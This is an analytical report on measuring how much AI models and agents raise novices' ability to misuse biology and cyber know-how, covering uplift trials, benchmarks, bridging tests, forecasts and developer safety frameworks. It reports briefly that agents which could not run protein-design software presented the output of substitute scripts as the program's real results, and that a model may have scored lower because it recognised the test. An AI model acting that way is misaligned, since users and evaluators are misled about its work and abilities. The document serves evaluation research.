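Both studies took place in 2025 and offered o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why these gains were so much larger than those in the laboratory trial. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Someone answering a question on a computer can paste in the problem and submit the model's answer, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the advice by hand. *From Protocol to Pipette* compares the two studies and concludes that AI is breaking down the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

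The study has some weaknesses. The same ten people provided the data for six of its eight task sets. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most beginners lack, and a few found answers to some of the public questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is rough. However, for one long virology task, participants received the key scientific paper but the models did not, which probably made the measured uplift smaller.

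*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence and that the task most relevant to misuse gave the noisiest results. The first objection is weaker, because low accuracy is not very reassuring if many people can try. A rise from one in twenty to one in six would more than triple the number who succeed.

The study can't show what Deep Research contributed, because everyone in the AI group had it. But models working alone often outscored novices who were using models, so the novices were losing some of the available help, perhaps by asking poor questions or rejecting correct answers. This suggests that handing the whole task to an agent would avoid some of those losses, even if the underlying model were no better. On tasks of this kind, the gap between the novices' scores and the models' own scores is a rough estimate of what people could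 gain by delegating.

### One model with and without browsing

OpenAI has published scores for o3 with and without browsing, which comes closer to isolating a tool's effect. Its system card for o3, from April 2025, reports results without browsing on two tests of factual accuracy. SimpleQA has 4,000 questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. Its later card for ChatGPT agent gives o3's results on both with browsing. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answered with false information:

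| Test | o3 without browsing | o3 with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 51% | 4.6% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 33% | 2.4% |

Browsing reduced these errors by more than 90% on both tests. The effect on uplift would be much smaller, because participants in a misuse trial can normally look up facts online themselves. The model's browsing would mainly help them with errors they would not have thought to check, so it could help beginners more than experts.

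The gains are smaller in practical biology. In July 2025 OpenAI tested models on unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it had written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and reported "some uplift from browsing". The questions were supposed to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field, so the gain suggests that at least some of this knowledge can be found in or inferred from written sources. But even with browsing, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions, which were also unpublished.

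Search therefore seems to help most when the answer is written down but hard to find. SecureBio's ten literature questions are an example: ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, would get four or more right about one time in twenty. This is fairly good evidence that the agent is better than o3, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

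### When browsing finds the test's answers

A model that can browse may find the answers to a test online, which OpenAI calls contamination. This raises the model's score without showing that the model can solve the problems.

Suppose a model can answer 40% of 100 questions without browsing, and the answers to 20 of the questions are online. With browsing, it gets all 20 right, plus 40% of the other 80, for a total of 52. Its score rises by 12 points, but on a new problem with no published answer it would do no better than before. Someone who took the higher score as a sign of greater uplift would overestimate how much browsing helps.

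OpenAI's questions about faulty laboratory protocols show how hard it is to prevent cheating when a model can browse the web. OpenAI based them on a public set of questions, whose writers had inserted errors into published protocols. A model with browsing might cheat by finding the published question and its answer. It might also find the original protocol and compare the two versions, which a beginner with a faulty protocol could do in real life. Blocking both kinds of search would remove some real help along with the cheating.

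Browsing can also lower a score if the answer key is wrong. ChatGPT agent answered 91.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, while o3 with browsing answered 95.4%. OpenAI investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the answer key.

Contamination affects trials with people as well. If control participants find the published answers, their success rate rises and the measured uplift falls. If only the AI group's tools find them, uplift looks larger than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new questions, keeping them unpublished, and checking whether the test appears in search logs.

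### What agents add when the tools are the same

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of ChatGPT agent come closer to isolating the effect of the model. The company gave the agent, o3 and o4-mini the same kind of computer, with common hacking tools installed, and had them attempt more than 100 public security challenges. It focused on results without browsing so that models could not look up published solutions. With 12 attempts per challenge, the agent performed about as well as the older models, doing slightly better at college level and slightly worse at high-school and professional level. OpenAI did not test whether the agent's browser and connectors would help a human attacker.

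In another test, the three models had to break into a simulated retailer's network. None succeeded alone or with a rough plan, but all three succeeded reliably when given partial code for the attack. A skilled person who could write that code might therefore gain much more from an agent than a beginner. A trial with beginners or a test of the agent working alone would not show this larger gain.

Agents can also introduce errors. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein design program, the agent could not install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures. SecureBio's experts noticed, but a beginner using the agent in July 2025 might have spent weeks working from invented results. The seven experts OpenAI invited to test the agent found it weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions,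 possibly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

More recent agents are better at using specialised software but still struggle with long jobs. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating such software. Many named the right program for a stated purpose about 80% of the time, according to *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, but all did worse when the same question was part of a realistic workflow. Even at 80% accuracy, an agent that had to make five independent choices would get all five right only about a third of the time.

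A person working with the agent could catch some of these mistakes. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that one model in the RAND tests often failed because it was wrong about which type of processor it could use. A user could easily have corrected this. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could do without safeguards. A low score for an agent working alone can therefore understate how much it would help a person.

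### Better models with the tools held fixed

A change of model alone can raise people's scores substantially on a written task. In Anthropic's planning trial, both AI groups had the same tools, but the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than the group with Claude Sonnet 4. Chance would not easily produce a gap that large, even in such small groups.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, using the same setup for each finding. By September 2026, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. For example, researchers found in 2023 that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were invented, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any.

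These findings are about how models behave, so the rate at which they expired can't be applied directly to uplift trials, but the pattern is still relevant. Most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer make, while findings about preferences and biases in judgement were more likely to last. A null result caused by wrong advice may therefore go out of date quickly, but one caused by poor manual skill should last longer.

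Models have also improved on biology tests. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they exceeded all of SecureBio's expert scores on fixed questions. Their results on tasks that required them to act as agents were strong but less conclusive. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Neither study measured what people could do with the models, but both suggest that someone comparing a 2025 chatbot with a 2026 agent should not credit the whole improvement to the agent's tools.

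Even a comparison using one model can go wrong if the model's safeguards change between the two tests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) records how often models refuse a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. Most results were stable from 6 October to 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. If researchers had tested that model as a chatbot in October and with new tools in November, they could have mistaken the drop in refusals for an effect of the tools. They should test the model with and without the tools over the same days.

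### METR's developer trial and its repeat

METR's trials of software developers show what can happen when researchers repeat one design with newer tools, though the trials are unrelated to misuse. In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

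Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. Companies that make AI products therefore can't rely on users' impressions to judge whether a new tool increases uplift.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after coding agents had become much more common, and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 others. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

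For the returning developers, the estimated effect went from a slowdown to a speedup within about a year. Dividing the second result by the first (0.82 / 1.19) suggests that newer AI reduced the time per task by about 31% compared with the AI of early 2025. That figure is rough because only some of the original developers returned, and they worked on different tasks. It also doesn't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of newer tools, because both had changed. To measure how much agents contributed, METR would have needed to assign some tasks to an agent and others to a chat window running the same model.

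METR considered the second set of results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This probably removed tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on any one task. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

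Misuse uplift trials could have a similar problem. Participants who spend weeks in one group can't hold back individual tasks, but people who depend on AI may refuse to join a study that could put them in the control group, or drop out if it does. The control group would then contain mostly people who are comfortable working without AI. If they are also better at the task without it, the trial would underestimate how much AI helps everyone else.

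## Can quicker tests fill the time between trials?

METR's second developer trial showed that repeating a trial can detect a change in how much AI helps, but METR reported the result six months after the trial began. AI developers add tools much faster than that. One response is to run quick tests at every release and trials less often, using the trials partly to check that the quick tests still predict what people can do.

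### Trials twice a year

In his post for METR, Righetti says it is infeasible to run a trial for every release. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, while developers keep running benchmarks on each model. Researchers would use the trial results to check the benchmarks. When models scored worse than experts on biology benchmarks, developers could cite the scores to help rule out serious risk. But models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model's answers.

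Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse by tightening safeguards. It doesn't cover models with downloadable weights, cases where the stakes between trials are too high, or long waits for the next trial. Even if a model stays on the developer's own computers, its release is only partly reversible, because tightening safeguards in March can't take back a plan that someone obtained in January.

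Two trials a year would also leave gaps of more than six months, because results take time to publish. Active Site published its results nearly eight months after its first session. If researchers started a trial every six months and took as long to publish, the newest published results would always cover models that participants had begun using about eight to 14 months earlier. Sharing early results privately with developers would shorten the delay.

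When decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. It could follow a trend but not assess every model. If it enrolled 153 people every eight weeks, matching the size and length of the 2025 trial, it would take about eight months to recruit the roughly 640 people needed to detect a doubling from that trial's control rate of 6.6%. Anthropic would release about ten models in that time at its 2026 pace.

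Righetti doesn't think cost is the main obstacle. He compares the 2025 trial's $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Rerunning a benchmark on each new model may save developers a lot of money, but he argues that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models couldn't beat experts, and models now overtake most benchmarks within months. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which companies could share or government institutes could pay.

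Skilled staff are harder to find. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year, and Righetti says the field most needs people who are very good at running operations. He expects later trials to be faster because the team has learned how to run one.

He also says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants, because most costs are fixed. That is true if everyone in the AI group chooses from the same set of models, as in 2025, but such a trial produces one average for the whole set. To learn whether a higher benchmark score goes with more uplift, researchers need a separate estimate, and therefore a separate randomly assigned group, for each model.

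### How a bridging test would work

A bridging test repeats a small part of a trial on both the old configuration and the new one. It could work like this:

1. Researchers choose a few steps from the trial that take hours rather than weeks, where many people failed and a new tool might help. Steps that about a third of people pass are convenient. Detecting a doubling from 30% takes about 42 people per group, compared with roughly 320 from 6.6%.
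2. The developer keeps the trial's configuration available, including its tools and system instructions.
3. When the developer adds an important tool, testers run both configurations on these steps without human participants, to see where the answers have changed.
4. Researchers then randomly assign new beginners to the old or the new configuration. Both groups work over the same days with the same safeguards.
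5. The developer compares the result with a limit that it set before the test. If the data can't rule out a change that large, it starts a new trial and strengthens its safeguards in the meantime.

The last step puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the same for uplift studies in general. They say researchers who get a null result should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data place the effect within preset limits.

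Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer's safety claim fails if its product makes novices five times as likely to succeed. The old trial's upper bound on that increase was 2.5 times, so the developer sets a limit of 5 / 2.5, or 2.0, on any further increase. The bridging test uses one planning step, with 100 novices on each configuration. Thirty pass with the old configuration and 42 with the new one, a ratio of 1.4 with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 2.04. The difference is not statistically significant, but the upper end of the interval is above 2.0, so the developer has to run a new trial.

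With 200 people per group and the same pass rates, the interval would run from 1.07 to 1.83. The new configuration would be significantly better than the old one, but the developer could keep relying on the trial because the interval excludes a doubling. A larger test also causes fewer false alarms. If the new tool made no difference, the developer would have to run a new trial about one time in ten with 100 people per group, and about one time in 200 with 200 per group.

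Quicker tests have to compare the current AI tool with the configuration used in the trial, not with the previous release, because small gains from successive updates can add up.

The example also assumes that a 1.4-fold gain on one step means a 1.4-fold gain on the whole task. The actual increase is larger if the tool also helps with later steps, and smaller if the extra people who pass the step then fail at the laboratory bench. Researchers can check the assumption only by including the bridging steps in the next full trial and comparing the gain on those steps with the gain on the whole task.

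Quick tests already fit into release schedules. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. In that time it ran four sets of fixed questions and two sets of agent tasks, and three scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the models. This resembles the third step above, except that SecureBio compared the models with other models instead of with the configuration used in a trial. No beginners took part, so a developer could not use the results to estimate uplift without knowing how scores relate to what people achieve.

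### Do benchmark gains predict uplift?

The best-known case is discouraging because it shows that models can far outscore experts on benchmarks without greatly helping beginners in a laboratory. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that the top score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over the period it covers, and that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Hong and colleagues chose the models for the 2025 trial by their scores on relevant biology benchmarks, and still found no significant uplift. The trial had no group using weaker models, so this result doesn't prove that scores and uplift are unrelated.

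Models' benchmark scores are more closely connected to novices' results on computer-based tasks, as the gains in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* show. But *From Protocol to Pipette* explains that this study tested novices on benchmark questions, so a model's benchmark score should predict their results fairly well. The score is much weaker evidence of how novices would perform in a laboratory.

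The most direct evidence comes from developers that ran the same kind of study on successive models. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published ratios, and Anthropic has reported the most:

| Task | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | | 1.82 | 1.97 |

On both tasks, newer or larger models gave more uplift, which supports the idea that uplift rises with ability. However, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported a ratio of 2.1 for the planning task, and Anthropic's next study reported 1.5 for the same model. That difference of 0.6 is four times the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies, so a bridging test needs to run the old configuration again.

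Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that would predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials. For a minor new version, a developer would enter its benchmark scores into the equation and run a human trial only as a spot check, or when predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance. Different risks would need different benchmarks, such as biology exams or exploit-writing tests.

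The proposal is sensible, but there is too little data for it to work yet. The paper's table of public studies has nine entries. Four give no figures, and the other five give nine ratios in total, for several different tasks. A model with three benchmarks and a constant would have four numbers to estimate from nine data points. If the gap between 2.1 and 1.5 is typical of the noise, a prediction of 2.5 would have a 95% range at least as wide as 1.4 to 3.6. That range includes 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, so the prediction could not show whether a new model was above or below the limit. Trials with several separate AI groups would supply the missing data fastest.

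### Choosing questions that still distinguish models

Many benchmark questions have also become too easy to be useful. Ellison and colleagues examined this at RAND in August 2026 with item response theory, a method from educational testing. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains, it estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty and informativeness of each question at the same time. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

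P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose an older model has an ability of 3, a newer one has an ability of 4, and a is 1. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, they score 95% and 98%. On a hard question with a difficulty of 3.5, they score 38% and 62%. On a benchmark with 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, the newer model would score only about 5 points higher overall, despite scoring 24 points higher on the hard questions. A developer who looked only at the total could miss a large improvement.

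Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, but that a set of difficult ones still separates models. A test run when a model is released could use only those difficult tasks. It could also be short, because *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports predicting performance from 1% to 3% of the questions, using data on 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

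This makes testing faster but not more relevant. Item response theory can identify questions that distinguish between models, but it can't identify which answers a beginner needs. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized to be relevant" to real-world risk, and benchmark data alone can't confirm that they are. Epoch AI finds it hard to know what high scores mean for risk, even on benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills. In the 2025 trial, many people made mistakes when choosing materials. A moderately difficult question about that choice may predict uplift better than a very hard question about a rare virus.

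Scores can also fall, or stop rising, for reasons unrelated to ability. Some benchmarks level off well below 100%, which *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* attributes partly to mistakes in the questions. Refusals are a more common cause. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several benchmarks into one index, on which some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. In SecureBio's GPT-5.5 test, the model's output included a refusal in every run of one agent task, yet many of those runs still met some of the criteria for a correct answer. Testers therefore need to record refusals and the usefulness of the output separately.

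A model may also do worse because it recognises the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests this as a possible explanation for a dip in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Before treating a fall in uplift on a bridging test as real, a developer should check for refusals and for signs that the model recognised the test.

The format of the test also matters for a new tool, because a multiple-choice score might not change at all when a developer adds an agent. *ABC-Bench* (2026) points out that many widely used biology benchmarks consist of short-answer or multiple-choice questions, while models increasingly use software to complete whole tasks. It instead gives agents biology tasks to carry out with software. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another such test in November 2026, with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.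 OpenAI built it because benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. Both are better starting points for a bridging test than short-answer or multiple-choice questions, but neither measures what a beginner could do with the agent.

### How well forecasters did

People can also make predictions directly, without a formula. Most of the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected beginners to do much better in the 2025 trial than they did, with or without AI. The median forecasts differed by group:

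| | Control group | AI group | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to the actual success rates, the virologists' were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. But the virologists' forecasts implied the ratio closest to the real one, and it was also near the later pooled estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. They seem to have overestimated beginners more than they overestimated AI. This comparison is rough, because a ratio of two medians is not the same as the median of each person's ratio. Parry and colleagues also warn that the differences between groups are noisy, with only 17 virologists in the sample.

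The overall median forecast for the AI group was about five times the true rate, so it would be a poor replacement for a trial. A developer relying on it would have acted as if AI more than doubled a beginner's chances.

The forecasters expected only slow change after 2025. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, and between 8% and 15% for 2030. In a group of 77, the medians equal about five and eight people, compared with four in 2025. The forecasters had overestimated AI earlier, but they may now be underestimating it, because they made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models avoid several of the earlier models' mistakes.

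The survey was more useful for deciding in advance what a result would mean. Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak under several hypothetical results from a 2026 trial. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded at the core tasks, it rose to 1.3%. A developer could choose its limit for a bridging test the same way, by asking experts beforehand how large an increase would change their view of the risk.

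The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's answers. This makes it easier to agree on a limit, but it doesn't mean the estimates are correct.

### Fixed versions, staggered launches and simulated participants

A bridging test is impossible if the old configuration no longer exists. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label every version of a model and its settings. For bridging tests, developers would have to keep the version available long after the trial ended. They could provide access through secure research environments, without releasing anything to the public. Preserving a configuration that includes tools is harder than storing a model. A copy of a 2025 model with web search will search the web as it is now, including pages published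 since the trial, so the old configuration may perform better than it did during the trial.

One interviewee suggested using staggered launches as natural experiments. Companies often can't give everyone a new feature at once, so researchers could compare people who have it with people still waiting, at little extra cost. The comparison is fair only if access doesn't depend on people's ability or motivation. A launch that starts with the most expensive plans fails this condition, because the people who pay for them probably differ from everyone else. A developer could avoid this by inviting people from a waiting list in random order.

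Researchers also can't observe whether ordinary customers complete harmful tasks, so they would need volunteers from the waiting list to attempt a harmless substitute. Many people with access wouldn't use the feature. If only one in five did, the average difference between the groups would be a fifth of the feature's effect on its users, and the study would need about 25 times as many people to detect it. Staggered launches are therefore better suited to measuring how a tool affects common, legitimate work, such as analysing data, than to replacing a misuse trial.

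The interviewee from an AI company proposed using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies. An agent can attempt a task many times overnight and expose unclear instructions or a loophole in the scoring before researchers pay any participants. Paskov and colleagues advise using agents alongside human participants, not instead of them, because an agent may not behave as a person would. Models working alone often outscored novices in the computer-based biology study, so a simulated novice may ask better questions and accept correct answers more often than a real one, and it can't reproduce the physical mistakes a beginner makes with a pipette.

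Researchers could test simulated novices against the 2025 trial by giving them the models from that summer and counting how many chose a workable approach to the cloning task. Only about half of the real participants who requested materials chose one. If nearly all of the simulated novices did, researchers could not trust them to predict how real beginners would use a newer product.

Replaying participants' original prompts on a new model avoids part of this problem because the questions come from real beginners. Experts then judge whether each answer would have led to the right decision. A developer could repeat this check at every release with a few hundred prompts from the steps where participants failed. Researchers would have to keep the prompts private so that developers could not train models on them.

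Replays become less realistic over time because people change how they ask AI tools for help. Someone in 2025 might have pasted in part of a file and asked one narrow question, while someone with a current agent might hand over the whole folder and ask it to do the job. Replaying the old prompts would then understate how much the new product can help. Replays are a good way to check whether a new model gives better advice, but a developer that adds an agent would still need to test it with new participants.

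## What developers do when they add tools

Each developer decides under its own rules whether a new tool needs testing, which tests to run and who judges the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all revised their rules since 2023, mostly by replacing fixed triggers with their own judgement.

### When a new feature counts at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. The deployment does not have to involve a new model. OpenAI's examples include an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, and "significant new features" that make the earlier reports on an existing model no longer reasonably applicable. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

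The exception for existing reports matters a good deal in biology, where OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. Once OpenAI has treated a model as High and accepted the safeguards, a tool that makes the model more useful to beginners would need a new assessment only if it undermined the safeguards or might take the model to Critical.

Some tools could make testing necessary even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI considers a model Critical in biology if people can connect it to tools and equipment and it can then produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A link to an automated laboratory could therefore require testing, while better web search probably would not. OpenAI also defines Critical in cybersecurity partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do, and it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September 2026.

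For each deployment that the rules cover, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. It chooses in advance the scores that would suggest the system may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and either decides whether the system has crossed the threshold or asks for a Deep Dive, which is a slower study such as expert red-teaming, an outside assessment or a laboratory trial. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

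A misuse uplift trial counts as a Deep Dive, so OpenAI runs one on a new agent only if the group asks for it. OpenAI does intend to run "periodic" Deep Dives to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing, which is close to Righetti's proposal for regular trials, but OpenAI doesn't say how often.

OpenAI runs its tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available software for letting the model use tools and work in steps. Even so, it regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from the model. This principle is sound, but it makes it harder for a company to justify a release by a low score, because that argument needs a ceiling. OpenAI promises to account for the uncertainty and to reassess its tests as techniques improve, but it doesn't specify how far below a threshold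 a score has to be.

The definition of High compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A trial whose control group has today's search engines measures a smaller uplift, so its upper bound alone isn't enough to show that a product is below High.

### A second set of rules from 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The two documents apply side by side:

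| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Can a tool alone trigger a new assessment? | Yes, if it makes the earlier reports inapplicable | Yes, if an integration materially increases risk |
| Which tests? | Automated tests, then Deep Dives on request | A full risk assessment; lighter tests are optional |
| Who decides? | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The same internal process |
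| How old may evidence be? | No fixed limit | A review every six months, with exceptions |
| Does OpenAI publish the result? | Yes for major deployments, with redactions | Details when a model launches |

The duty to update a report, shown in the right-hand column, applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act, and the six-month review applies only to the most capable of them. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

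The first exception refers to the model's capabilities, so someone could read it as excusing a product that has gained an agent while the model stayed the same. The separate trigger for integrations closes most of that gap, but only when OpenAI judges the added risk material. The second exception is reasonable for a company about to assess a successor anyway, but less reassuring if customers keep using the old model with new tools.

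OpenAI's framework requires the company to document why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop holding. For a null result from a chat-only trial, one such condition could be that the product gains the ability to run code. Knowing these conditions would help anyone who wants to reuse an old trial, but the framework does not specifically commit OpenAI to publishing them.

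OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is still the latest version. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, explaining in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current one.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind dropped fixed schedules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) and every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, applied the deadline to published risk reports, which are due every three to six months.

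Google DeepMind made a similar change. In May 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025 it planned to assess risk again when a later version of a released model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

Compute was always a poor trigger for retesting after a tool launch, because a developer can connect a browser to a finished model without further training. Only the calendar rule would have led to new tests after such a change, and they would have come late. If a developer launches tools at random points in the cycle, the average wait for the next round of tests is six weeks under a three-month rule and three months under a six-month rule.

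A rule based on judgement can lead to earlier testing than one based on a fixed number of months, since a developer can test an agent before launching it. But this depends on the developer recognising that the agent matters. Outsiders also find such a rule harder to check, because they can't see a company's internal assessment of what is "meaningful".

### What recent system cards contain

OpenAI's system cards from the autumn of 2026 record several releases that did not involve a new flagship model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. On 29 September it added an appendix to that card about a new product called dots, which are agents that run on Astra and pursue a goal between conversations.

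Smaller updates can get their own card. On 7 October, 15 days after adding GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for an update to both models. It has sections on jailbreaks, hidden instructions in outside material, false answers and deceiving users. Developers can run most of these tests automatically, so they can repeat them after two weeks.

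OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. It says readers should generally not compare these scores directly with those in older cards, because the questions and graders change too. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. These are further reasons to rerun the old configuration when measuring what a tool has added.

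Trials with people are much harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on 30 October 2026, covers a model built for life-science research. It lists eight biology tests by name. They are sets of questions and prediction tasks for the model, and none of the names refers to a human trial. Two of the tests, on laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting, belong to the same families OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Reusing them makes it easier to follow a trend, but they can't show whether a beginner would get further with the newer product.

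In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out three tests from the November card for GPT-6.2 that he had not seen before. The first measures how well the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis, and uses 21 results from seven academics. The second measures whether the model can develop new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, with harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones.

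All three measure the model rather than a person using it. The simulated laboratory is the most relevant to tools because it bears on whether an agent could take over work that held beginners back. But simulated equipment doesn't break or run out of materials, so a high score would be stronger evidence of the model's ability to plan and direct the work than of its ability to finish it in a real laboratory.

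The shift towards such tests makes sense for a company that already treats its models as High, because it now needs to know whether a model is approaching Critical more than whether it gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for the two thresholds. Once a model is treated as High, the safety claim for ordinary users rests mainly on safeguards, so the tests of those safeguards have to match the released product.

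### Three weeks of testing before a launch

OpenAI gave outside testers several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), they used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One had its biological classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set that customers would get.

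| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The model's biological abilities had not clearly jumped, but its refusals had changed. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening, while earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused more often. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

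Customers would therefore have had some protection even without the correction, but one layer of that protection had largely failed in that test. Anyone who assumed that the result for GPT-6 Astra still applied would have missed this failure. SecureBio found it in four days and finished its work in 18 days, about a third of the time participants spent in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Testers also have little time with the final product. SecureBio had the launch candidates for one week before its final report was due. A week is enough to repeat automated tests but probably too short to recruit, train and observe a group of beginners.

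### Matching the tools to the claim

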